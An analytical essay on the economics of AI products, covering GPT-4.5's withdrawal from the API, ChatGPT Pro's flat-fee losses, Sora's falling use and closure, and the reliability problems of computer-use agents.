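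OpenRouter's data leave out private apps and apps outside the top 20, and most of OpenAI's large customers presumably bought from OpenAI directly. Fradkin also notes that OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and from chatting with fictional characters, so a model that was popular for, say, drafting sales emails could be missing from the data. GPT-4.5's true share of OpenAI's API sales could easily have been several times larger than 0.4%.

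It is less likely that GPT-4.5 just needed more time to find buyers. Fradkin found that use of three early-2025 releases jumped at once and settled within a few weeks. One of them was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three days before GPT-4.5. By mid-April OpenAI would have had a fair idea of how many developers wanted its model at that price.

### What the extra money bought

The table compares the prices of GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's other models, using figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo* and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 announcement. The last column gives the cost of one request in which the model reads 10,000 tokens, such as a long report, and writes 1,000.

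| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 | $0.90 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 | $0.21, plus reasoning |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 | $0.035 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | $0.028 |

The figure for o1 is too low because it leaves out the tokens o1 writes while reasoning, which OpenAI also charges for. But o1 would have to write about 11,500 of those tokens before the request cost as much as it does with GPT-4.5. Discounts didn't help much either. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists cached input at half price, which would bring the GPT-4.5 request down to 52.5 cents at best.

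GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o. These are the scores OpenAI published at the two launches:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 47% | not given |
| Following difficult instructions (internal test) | 54.0% | 29.2% | 51.3% | 49.1% |
| Tracing links through a long text (Graphwalks) | 72.3% | 41.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% |
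| Freelance programming jobs, by value (SWE-Lancer) | 37.3% | 32.6% | 32.1% | 35.1% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |
| Editing code (Aider polyglot) | 44.9% | 18.2% | 61.7% | 52.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 48.1% |

Some cheaper model could usually match GPT-4.5. A developer who wanted a model for mathematics could use o1, and one who wanted to fix software could use GPT-4.1 at a thirtieth of the price. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* collects results from the code-editing test, on which a rival model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 60% without reasoning and 65% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only $3 per million input tokens. GPT-4.5's clearest advantages were in factual knowledge and in understanding complicated instructions.

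OpenAI also promoted the model's writing and emotional intelligence, which these tests barely measure. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 63.2% of professional queries, 57.0% of everyday ones and 56.8% of creative ones. Two identical models would each score 50%, so on everyday and creative queries most people would often have been just as happy with GPT-4o's cheaper answer.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on how many requests a job takes. GPT-4.5 cost 86.5 cents more than GPT-4o for the example request. Someone whose time is worth $60 an hour earns that in 52 seconds, so a slightly better answer to one important question could easily pay for itself. But an agent that sends 200 such requests to finish a programming task would cost $180 with GPT-4.5 and $7 with GPT-4o. By April, GPT-4.1 was also better than GPT-4.5 at the task. This would explain why GPT-4.5 did so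 much better in OpenRouter's chatroom than in Cline.

Some customers did find GPT-4.5 worth the money. In OpenAI's announcement thread, one developer called the API "UNDERPRICED" and expected to spend more than $100,000 a month on it, while another replied that a good prompt could get almost the same result from a cheaper model. In the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), several people offered to pay more, and one suggested doubling the price. These were the model's most enthusiastic users, and nobody can check what they spent. One participant said OpenAI had been giving away $75 of tokens a day to developers who shared their data, so some of the enthusiasm may have been for a free product.

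The most natural reading is that GPT-4.5 was too expensive for what it added. OpenAI could have tested this directly by cutting the price and seeing whether use rose, but it never did. Comparing different models is a poor substitute, because better models tend to cost more, which hides much of the effect of price. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand was not very sensitive to price. If customers responded that weakly to a change in one model's price, OpenAI could have doubled the price of GPT-4.5, lost about 4% of its use and nearly doubled its revenue, which is hard to believe.

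### Keeping a large model loaded

OpenAI closed GPT-4.5 instead of raising the price, even though some customers may have been willing to pay more. One possible reason is that a very large model ties up a minimum number of chips, however few people use it.

To answer requests, chips must hold the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in their memory. According to Kahn, outside experts guessed that GPT-4.5 had as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds about 0.14 terabytes, so the model would need at least 36 chips, plus room for the conversations it was handling. A smaller model might fit on one chip or a few, and the company could shut down spare copies when demand fell. With GPT-4.5, it would have to keep at least 36 chips running or switch the model off.

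A lightly used model also uses chips less efficiently. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that a model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the whole model from memory for each token. They can use the same read to extend many customers' answers, so serving a handful of customers takes nearly as much reading as serving many.

These costs are real but small. Suppose, generously, that GPT-4.5 had 6.7 trillion parameters and that OpenAI gave it 96 H200 chips, twice what the parameters alone would need. The hardware might cost $6 million. Spread over four years, that is

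$6,000,000 ÷ (4 × 365) ≈ $4,100 a day

$4,100 ÷ $150 per million output tokens ≈ 27 million output tokens a day

Twenty-seven million tokens a day is only about 320 a second, or roughly ten people at once receiving answers at 30 tokens a second. Customers pay for input as well, so about 4,600 of the example requests a day would also have been enough.

At $5,400 a week, or about $780 a day, the 20 apps on OpenRouter alone would have covered nearly a fifth of this. The developer who expected to spend $100,000 a month would have covered four-fifths of it by doing so. Electricity, staff and a second copy of the model for reliability might double or triple the bill, but OpenAI could still have covered it with a tiny fraction of its API business. Fixed costs could have made GPT-4.5 unprofitable only if almost nobody used it.

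A stronger objection is that GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for almost a year after it left the API, so OpenAI had to keep at least one copy loaded anyway. Closing the API can't have freed the minimum set of chips needed to hold a copy, unless OpenAI was running a separate set for developers.

OpenAI's handling of o1-pro does favour the fixed-cost explanation. It kept o1-pro in the API much longer than GPT-4.5, although o1-pro was even more expensive, at $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens. The later o3-pro ran on the same underlying model as o3 but spent longer thinking. If o1-pro was related to o1 in the same way, it needed no chips of its own, and OpenAI could keep selling it to a few customers at almost no extra cost. GPT-4.5 had no cheaper version to share chips with. Even so, the sums are so small that the cost of separate chips probably mattered less to OpenAI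 than the work of maintaining another model.

### What else the chips could have earned

The purchase price of a chip is the wrong cost to use when chips are scarce. If OpenAI couldn't get more of them, then every chip running GPT-4.5 was unavailable for something else, and the real cost was whatever that other use would have brought in. A seller in this position should compare

revenue per chip-hour = (price per million tokens × millions of tokens sold per hour) ÷ number of chips

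for each model, and give its chips to the one that earns most.

OpenAI's average prices for typical use were $68 per million tokens for GPT-4.5 and $1.84 for GPT-4.1. Imagine that 96 chips can run either model. With GPT-4.5 they sell 4 million tokens an hour, and with GPT-4.1 they sell 200 million. (Both quantities are invented, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.) Then

GPT-4.5: $68 × 4 ÷ 96 = $2.83 per chip-hour

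GPT-4.1: $1.84 × 200 ÷ 96 = $3.83 per chip-hour

and OpenAI would earn a third more from the cheap model. In general, GPT-4.5 loses this comparison whenever the same chips could sell more than 37 times as many GPT-4.1 tokens, because its average price was 37 times as high. Low demand makes that more likely, since the formula counts the tokens customers buy and not the number the chips could produce.

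Doubling the price might not have been enough. To match GPT-4.1 in this example, OpenAI would have had to sell 2.7 million GPT-4.5 tokens an hour at $136 per million, so customers would have had to keep buying two-thirds as much as before. The enthusiasts in the forum might have done so, but customers who were already unsure whether it beat GPT-4.1 would probably have left. Once sales had shrunk to what one copy of the model could serve, raising the price further wouldn't have freed any more chips.

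A price cut would have attracted more customers and shown whether price had kept them away, but OpenAI would have needed more chips to serve them. At launch it didn't have enough even for its $20-a-month subscribers. So scarce chips may have caused the low sales indirectly, by keeping the price high.

Besides selling existing models, OpenAI needed chips to train new ones, which earn nothing until they are finished. It mentioned this trade-off when it released GPT-4.5 and again when it withdrew the model. Outsiders can't calculate what an hour of training was worth to OpenAI in April 2025, but a company racing to finish GPT-5 might well have valued it above an hour of selling either existing model.

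Scarce chips and low demand are partly incompatible explanations. Closing the API would have freed many chips only if many developers were using GPT-4.5 at 26 times the price of GPT-4o, and in that case it wasn't such a commercial failure. The OpenRouter figures suggest that few were. But Altman's complaint about GPUs was about ChatGPT, where subscribers paid a flat fee and had no reason to limit their use.

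My best guess is that OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 high because it was expensive to run and chips were short, and few developers thought it was worth the money. GPT-4.1 then gave most developers a better option, and OpenAI decided that the remaining sales didn't justify the chips and the engineers' time. Only OpenAI knows how much each of these factors mattered.

### Expensive models that sold well

Anthropic's Opus models are a useful comparison because they cost more than most and sold very well. In August 2026, Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Opus 4.8 still took 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, and Sonnet 4.6 came second with 8.3%, according to billing data Willison cites from 70,000 companies that use Ramp's payment cards. Anthropic's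 run rate was $65 billion at the end of that month. If Ramp's customers were typical, which is doubtful, Opus 4.8 was bringing in about $18 billion a year.

Mythos, the tier above Opus, had a more mixed reception. Before its release, Anthropic described it as "very expensive for us to serve" in a leaked draft quoted by WaveSpeed. Anthropic opened a version to the public in June 2026 as Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50, twice the price of Opus. Fable came third in the Ramp data, behind Sonnet 4.6, and Willison thinks its cost made it less popular. It was also only weeks old and had restrictions that Opus lacked. Anthropic blocked its answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and usually had Opus 4.8 respond instead (Fortune, 2026). Third place needn't mean poor sales, since even 2% of Anthropic's run rate would be $1.3 billion a year.

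Here is what the example request would cost with each of these models, next to the cheaper model that a customer of the same company would most naturally have chosen instead:

| Model | One request | Cheaper alternative | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $0.90 | GPT-4o, $0.035 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $0.15 | Claude Opus 4.8, $0.075 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.075 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, $0.045 | 1.7 |

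Opus cost two-thirds more than Sonnet, while GPT-4.5 cost 26 times as much as GPT-4o and competed with models that were better at programming, the work businesses were buying the most tokens for. A high price is therefore a plausible explanation for poor sales when a much cheaper model does nearly the same job, but a weak one when the expensive model does something its customers can't get elsewhere.

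Anthropic's experience also shows that a company short of chips doesn't have to withdraw an expensive model. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Anthropic's stock market prospectus says that it has operated with too little compute. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale but made subscribers to its workplace plans pay for it by the token, which *What do Anthropic's recent pricing moves imply for the long-term pricing* describes as a temporary measure until supply caught up with demand. In November it cut the price to $8 and $40 when it released Fable 5.2. CloudZero reports that a finished task at maximum effort cost roughly twice as much as with Fable 5.1, so the cut was smaller than it looks.

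The comparison is limited because none of these Claude models cost close to $75 per million input tokens. Anthropic had also cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, before the rapid growth of 2026. The cut may have contributed to that growth, but the models were also improving quickly, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Customers will pay more for a piece of AI work than the 90 cents that one answer from GPT-4.5 cost. An agent that sends 100 of the example requests to Opus 4.8 costs $7.50, more than eight times as much, and businesses were buying such work in enormous quantities by 2026. They were paying for finished programming tasks, whereas GPT-4.5 mostly offered a somewhat better reply.

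## Separating low demand from high running costs: premium subscriptions and Sora

GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and had few buyers, but a release can have either problem without the other, so losses alone don't show that demand was weak. ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month subscription, lost money at first because of heavy use, which exceeded what the company had expected. The video app Sora also lost money, while its daily users fell by half.

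### How ChatGPT Pro lost money

OpenAI launched Pro on 5 December 2024. It offered unlimited access to the company's most powerful models, including an expanded version of o1, for ten times the price of ChatGPT Plus, according to Fortune (2024). A month later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on it because "people use it much more than we expected", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*. Altman had set the price himself and expected it to make some money, according to ITPro's *'People use it much more than we expected'*.

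Pro was selling well at the time. On 1 January 2025, its subscribers accounted for 0.7% of OpenAI's paying customers but 5.8% of its consumer sales, according to transaction data in Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025* (2025). The technology news site The Information reported that Pro was bringing in at least $25 million a month early that year and growing faster than OpenAI's enterprise business, according to The Decoder.

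At $200 each, $25 million a month means at least 125,000 subscribers. If they were 0.7% of paying customers, OpenAI had about 18 million paying customers. That is plausible, since another report by The Information, summarised by Cyprus Mail (2025), put the number at about 35 million by July, or roughly 5% of weekly users. The estimates are rough, but they all point to a small group willing to pay ten times the usual price.

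### Why a flat fee attracts heavy users

A flat fee puts off the people who would be cheapest to serve. Suppose someone makes n requests a month, each worth v to them, and each request costs the company c to answer. If the monthly fee is F, then

the person gains by subscribing if n × v > F

the company makes money on them if n × c < F

so the only profitable subscribers are those for whom n lies between F/v and F/c. Take a fee of $200, a value of 50 cents per request and a cost of 20 cents. (The value and the cost are invented, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.) The profitable range is then 400 to 1,000 requests a month, or about 13 to 33 a day. Lighter users don't join, and the heaviest users have the most to gain from joining.

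Here is what could happen with 100 such subscribers:

| Subscribers | Requests a month, each | Fees | Cost of answering | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 light users | 450 | $8,000 | $3,600 | $4,400 |
| 40 regular users | 900 | $8,000 | $7,200 | $800 |
| 20 heavy users | 2,500 | $4,000 | $10,000 | −$6,000 |
| All 100 | 1,040 on average | $20,000 | $20,800 | −$800 |

The company loses money overall, although it makes a profit on four subscribers out of five.

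Raising the price can increase the loss. At $250 a month the light users would leave, because 450 requests are worth only $225 to them. The remaining 60 subscribers would together pay $15,000 and cost $17,200 to serve, so the loss would grow from $800 to $2,200. Economists call this adverse selection, and health insurers have the same problem when healthy customers cancel after a price rise.

Limiting use works better. If the company capped everyone at 1,500 requests a month, it would make a profit of $3,200, and the heavy users would still have good reason to stay. Halving the inference cost of each request would help even more, turning the $800 loss into a profit of $9,600.

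Flat fees also encourage people to use a product more, because each extra request costs a subscriber nothing. Subscribers may as well send a request that is worth five cents to them, even if it costs the company 20 cents. Heavy use of Pro is therefore weaker evidence of demand than the $200 fees.

API prices give a sense of how quickly a subscriber could use up the fee. When OpenAI began selling o1-pro through the API in March 2025, the GPT-4.5 example request (10,000 tokens read and 1,000 written) would have cost $2.10, not counting reasoning tokens. Pro subscribers got much the same model for a flat $200 a month, which would have bought about three such requests a day at API prices. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than its API prices, but an enthusiastic programmer could easily send dozens of requests a day.

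### Rationing the premium plans

OpenAI considered charging by use, but it kept the flat fee and limited what the fee buys. In September 2026, it also stopped selling the $200 plan to new customers for almost three weeks. Keverenge (2026) explains in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that OpenAI paused sign-ups on 10 September because of unprecedented demand for GPT-6 Astra, and new customers could buy only the $100 version of Pro. OpenAI wouldn't have turned customers away if it had been struggling to sell subscriptions.

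When OpenAI reopened the plan on 30 September, it kept the same price but cut the usage allowance by about half, measured at API prices. OpenAI argued that its newer models were cheaper, so each dollar of the allowance bought more usage. It also promised not to bring back the five-hour usage limit.

*‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that existing subscribers were due to lose half their allowance a month later. OpenAI introduced a $500 plan at the same time. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists faster responses from Astra as the feature that the $100 and $200 plans lack.

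After subscribers complained, OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October and announced that it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that OpenAI told $200 subscribers their use of Codex and ChatGPT Work would stay the same, so for them the doubling only offset the planned halving. OpenAI hasn't revealed the exact allowances, so outsiders can't work out how much it costs the company to serve a subscriber who uses their full allowance.

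OpenAI turned customers away in September because of heavy demand, then doubled its limits in October, which is odd. It may have got more chips or made its models cheaper to run. But consumers spent less in October than OpenAI had expected, so it may have had spare chips or wanted to keep its existing subscribers. The earlier, lower limits could themselves have discouraged some people from signing up that month.

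OpenAI is still tightening some limits. It has been testing a single allowance for ordinary chats and the Work agent, and some heavy users would run out sooner under it. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* reports that the shared allowance should reach Plus, Pro and Business plans in December 2026.

### How many people pay for premium plans?

At the start of 2026 OpenAI forecast that the number of Pro users would double during the year but stay below 1% of its 122 million consumer subscribers, according to The Information. It expected Plus to shrink by 80% to about 9 million subscribers, as tens of millions moved to Go, a plan that costs $8 a month in the US and shows ads.

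A plan with so few subscribers can still bring in a lot of revenue. One per cent of 122 million is about 1.2 million people, who would pay $244 million a month at $200 each. Nine million Plus subscribers would pay $180 million. So on OpenAI's forecast, Pro could bring in more than Plus with about a seventh as many subscribers. But $244 million is an upper limit, and the total would be closer to half that if most Pro users chose the $100 plan.

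Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Max. Anthropic's revenue from everything except usage-based sales to businesses was about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That total includes the cheaper Claude Pro plan, so Max must have brought in less, but it could still bring in billions of dollars a year.

Google launched its AI Ultra plan at about $250 a month in May 2025, and xAI launched SuperGrok Heavy at $300 a month that July. These launches suggest that other companies also expected people to pay such prices, although a company might offer an expensive plan mainly to match its rivals.

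Press reports in March 2025 said OpenAI planned to charge $2,000 to $20,000 a month for specialised agents. The most expensive Pro plan in late 2026 costs $500, and subscribers who run out can buy credits for some features. Some people do now use AI on the scale the reported prices implied. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers were each using around $600 of tokens a day, or about $12,600 in a month with 21 working days. They don't pay the bill, so this isn't evidence of what customers would spend. But it helps explain why companies charge for the heaviest work by the token, since a $200 subscription would cover only a third of a day of such use.

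### Sora's downloads and daily users

Sora had the opposite problem, in that it struggled to keep people interested. OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025, for iPhones only and by invitation. It reached a million downloads within five days, faster than ChatGPT had, and topped Apple's App Store. In its launch announcement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), OpenAI said the release might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the original ChatGPT.

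Sora downloads peaked in November. The table gives estimates from the app-tracking firm Appfigures for iPhone and Android combined. The figures up to January are from Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, and the last figure is from iAfrica.

| Month | Downloads (millions) | Total so far (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| October | 2.5 | 3.0 |
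| November | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| December | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| February | 1.1 | 10.7 |

Other published totals look inconsistent with these, mainly because they cover different things. Sherwood News reported just over 6 million downloads in roughly the first three months, but it counted only iPhones. The table shows 8.4 million by the end of December, and the other 2.4 million or so would be Android downloads. Android can't explain a smaller gap at the end of October, when the app was still only on iPhones. Sherwood News gives nearly 2.7 million downloads by then, and the table gives 3 million. Appfigures may have revised its estimates.

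Several articles also mention a 45% fall in downloads by January, measured from December. The fall from the November peak was more than 60%.

Downloads mostly measure curiosity, though. Retention is a better test of demand, because people have to choose the product again after the novelty wears off. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) reports, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb, that Sora's worldwide user count peaked at about a million soon after launch and later fell below 500,000. Kotaku describes these as daily users. People downloaded the app about 7.7 million times from November to February, so most of these newcomers must have stopped using it or opened it only occasionally.

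Sora's monthly figures look better than its daily ones. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives an average of 4.7 million monthly users in March, based on data from Sensor Tower, another app-tracking firm. If both counts are roughly right, only about one in ten of those people used Sora on a typical day, which is a poor result for an app that OpenAI hoped would become a social network.

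ChatGPT did much better by this test. Earnest Analytics found that ChatGPT had historically kept its paying customers longer than any other AI tool in the firm's data, and that Anthropic and Google's Gemini routinely kept more than half of theirs. Retention at Midjourney, an image generator, had declined steadily. ChatGPT Pro was only a month old at the time, so these figures don't directly measure whether its subscribers stayed.

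### Did Sora cost $1 million a day or $15 million?

The higher figure comes from a *Forbes* estimate in the autumn of 2025. Windows Central explains that Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, assumed that a ten-second clip took 40 minutes of GPU time and that a GPU cost just under $2 an hour to rent, which gives about $1.30 a clip. At that price, OpenAI would have had to generate about 11.5 million clips a day to spend $15 million.

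*Forbes* started from an estimated 4.5 million app users, who would each have had to make between two and three clips a day. But if only a million people used Sora on its busiest days, they would have needed to make more than 11 each. Free users could make about five a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On those figures, the most that free users could have cost is

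1,000,000 users × 5 clips × $1.30 = $6.5 million a day

OpenAI may have allowed more clips at launch, and ChatGPT subscribers and API customers made clips too. Still, $15 million a day looks too high even for the peak. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* also warned that this estimate depended on uncertain inputs, including chip prices and the number of videos.

The lower, more recent figure comes from one person familiar with the matter, who told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, that would pay for about 770,000 clips a day, or between one and two for each of 500,000 users, which is quite believable. The comparison is inexact because the loss is net of revenue and may include salaries or other costs that *Forbes* left out.

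So the two figures probably describe different things at different times, and only the lower one is useful for judging the closure. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) still cited the figure of $15 million a day in April 2026, long after daily use had halved.

Cost was a problem even when Sora was popular. On 30 October 2025, a month after launch, Sora's head, Bill Peebles, called the economics "completely unsustainable", according to Futurism. Most people used the app for free, so each new user increased the loss. Falling demand probably reduced Sora's losses and can't have caused them, but it also gave OpenAI less reason to accept them.

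### What the in-app revenue leaves out

Appfigures estimates that people spent $2.1 million inside the app over its lifetime, according to iAfrica. Spending peaked at $540,000 in December and fell to $367,000 in January, Dataconomy reports. Even December's spending averaged about $17,000 a day, less than 2% of the reported daily loss.

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers, and these figures leave that revenue out. Plus subscribers could make longer clips than free users, and Pro subscribers could use a better version of the model. Because a $20 subscription also pays for ChatGPT, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of it to credit to Sora.

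The fair measure is the revenue response, here the fees of people who would otherwise have cancelled or never subscribed. To cover an extra $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month, Sora would have had to attract or keep 1.5 million Plus subscribers or 150,000 Pro subscribers. The Plus figure is roughly 4% of OpenAI's subscribers in July 2025. That isn't absurd, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have believed that Sora brought in or kept that many. Jin and Toonkel report that the company first planned to keep selling video generation through ChatGPT, then decided to drop it entirely. It probably wouldn't have done that if it had expected a million subscribers to leave.

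In-app spending also excludes API sales. OpenAI charged developers $1 for a ten-second clip from the standard Sora 2 model and $3 for one from Sora 2 Pro. If the standard clip cost $1.30 to generate, OpenAI lost 30 cents on each one it sold through the API, so selling more of them would have increased its total loss.

Business customers might eventually have paid more. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer. OpenAI had begun testing a version for companies, and Disney hoped to use it for marketing and special effects as early as the spring. Sora's closure ended the deal before any money changed hands, according to Axios. OpenAI never found out how much film studios would have paid.

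### Where Sora's chips went

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. It set 26 April as the last day for the app and website and 24 September for the API, according to 80 Level's *Sora Was Reportedly Costing OpenAI $1 Million Per Day*.

OpenAI used the freed chips for programming and business products. Jin and Toonkel report that it was within weeks of finishing a model code-named Spud and needed capacity for the products that would run on it. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI had moved Sora's computing resources to Spud before it announced the closure. It also cancelled training of a new video model and reassigned the Sora team to longer-term work such as robotics. The Decoder attributes the closure largely to pressure from Anthropic, which was ahead in the business market, and adds that OpenAI had copyright problems and worried that low-quality videos would damage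 its brand.

If the whole $1 million a day went to renting chips at $2 an hour, Sora was using about 21,000 chips around the clock. That is more than 200 times the 96 chips assumed earlier for one copy of GPT-4.5, so closing Sora could have freed enough chips to make a real difference to OpenAI's other products.

The earlier test of revenue per chip-hour also suggests that OpenAI had a good reason to move them. In its best month, Sora's in-app sales came to about 3.5 cents per chip-hour. Even if subscriptions and the API had brought in 20 times as much, the total would have been about 70 cents, well below the rental price. Keeping Sora would have meant accepting a large loss while OpenAI looked for paying customers and prepared for a stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argues that unprofitable, compute-heavy products were bound to be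 cut first.

### Paying customers for other AI video products

Customers paid for other AI video products even though demand for Sora was low. Asplund estimates that Higgsfield, which sells video tools to creators, had annual recurring revenue (roughly, current subscription revenue projected over a year) of $300 million, up from $200 million in 2025. Synthesia, which makes videos for businesses, was at $146 million, up 80% in a year, and Runway, which is popular with filmmakers, was at $90 million, up 180%. These are estimates by an investment research firm, but they are so much larger than Sora's in-app sales that even big errors wouldn't change the comparison.

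Asplund thinks Sora suffered because it generated a clip from a written prompt and had no proper editing tools. People making videos for work usually need to revise and combine clips. People who wanted entertainment already had TikTok and Instagram, where much of the audience for AI videos was watching them.

Sora had also lost its technical lead. Around the time of the closure, Sora 2 Pro was 19th in a ranking of video models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well behind models from ByteDance, Google and others. Kling, a Chinese rival, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, against Sora's 4.7 million. In the week after OpenAI's announcement, Kling's weekly users rose by only about 100,000, or 4%. That might mean few Sora users were keen to find a replacement, but Sora was still working that week, so they didn't need one yet.

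### Demand and running cost together

The grid places the main cases by demand and by running cost relative to what customers paid.

| | Low running cost | High running cost |
|---|---|---|
| **High demand** | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro in January 2025 |
| **Low demand** | GPT-6.2, provisionally | GPT-4.5, Sora |

Opus is in the low-cost column because inference costs are a small share of Anthropic's revenue, although the company doesn't publish inference costs for each model. GPT-6.2 is the least certain entry. Most of OpenAI's shortfall seems to predate it, and its lower prices suggest but don't prove that it is cheap to run. ChatGPT agent is in the bottom row because most of its early users reportedly left, but its running cost is unclear.

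Inference has been getting cheaper, which helps the products in the right-hand column. Lower costs alone could have made ChatGPT Pro profitable, as long as its subscribers didn't use up the savings by sending more requests. GPT-4.5 might have attracted more customers if lower costs had let OpenAI cut its price. Sora's app was already free, so a price cut couldn't have won back the half of its daily users who had stopped opening it.

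## Checking reliability: Operator and ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent had four million weekly paying users around its launch in July 2025, and fewer than one million within months. Unreliability is a better explanation for the drop than price, since the agent cost subscribers nothing extra. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in one step out of 20 will fail most 20-step tasks, and a user who has to watch it and repair the damage can easily lose more time than they save. That would explain why people who tried the agent gave up on it, though most subscribers never tried it.

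### How a computer-use agent works

An ordinary program controls another program through an API, which only works if someone has built one. A computer-use agent uses the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person, so in principle it can operate any software. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the loop that Operator ran through:

1. The system takes a screenshot and gives it to the model, along with the user's request and a record of earlier steps.
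2. The model reasons in writing about what is on the screen and what to do next.
3. It chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point, scrolling or typing some text.
4. The system carries out the action and takes a new screenshot.
5. The loop repeats until the model judges that it has finished or needs the user.

Operator needed the user to step in fairly often. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it asked the user to take over to enter passwords and payment details and to solve CAPTCHAs. It was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. On email and financial sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise it closely.

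The loop is slow because the model has to read an image and think before almost every click. If each round took ten seconds, 30 rounds would take five minutes, and a person can often do the same job in two. Most ChatGPT agent tasks took 5 to 30 minutes at launch, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent to Automate Online Tasks and Enhance Productivity*. Newer agents save time by choosing several actions from one screenshot, but this is risky if the screen changes between actions.

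### From a developer beta to a browser

Anthropic released the first of these products, a public beta for developers, on 22 October 2024. Developers had to supply the computer themselves and send Claude the screenshots (Willison, *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, 2024). Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and said Claude had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. Google followed at the end of the year with a limited release of agents built on Gemini 2.0, including Project Mariner, which worked inside the Chrome browser. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) lists Google's release among Operator's forerunners.

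OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025. It ran on a computer that OpenAI hosted, so customers had nothing to set up, but only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US could use it. Pro had more than 125,000 subscribers worldwide at the time, on the estimate given earlier, so Operator couldn't have reached a large audience however good it was. OpenAI also warned that Operator struggled with slideshows and calendars.

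ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on 17 July 2025. It could still click around websites, and it added a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running code. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that many of the requests sent to Operator were better suited to deep research, an existing ChatGPT feature that reads many web pages and writes a report. These users wanted information, so Operator's ability to click was little help to them. OpenAI gave Pro subscribers 400 messages a month with the agent and other paying users 40.

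In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and withdrew it on 9 August 2026. PC Format's *OpenAI wyłącza jeden ze swoich głośnych produktów* (2026) says in its headline that the browser completely failed to catch on. That may be true, but OpenAI announced the closure on the same day as ChatGPT Work, its new agent for businesses, which came with a browser for agents and a desktop app that could browse the web. So the closure is only weak evidence that people didn't want an agent in their browser.

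### How many people used ChatGPT agent?

The best figures come from a person with knowledge of the project who spoke to The Information. At its peak, ChatGPT agent had four million weekly users, about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users and 0.6% of its 680 million total weekly users. OpenAI's internal goal was 10% of weekly users.

That goal is puzzling because only paying customers could use the agent, and 10% of 680 million is 68 million people, almost twice the 35 million who were paying. Either OpenAI planned to open the agent to free users, or the goal referred to paying users and the agent briefly met it. The later figure of under one million is less than 3% of paying users, so the agent ended up far short of the goal on either reading.

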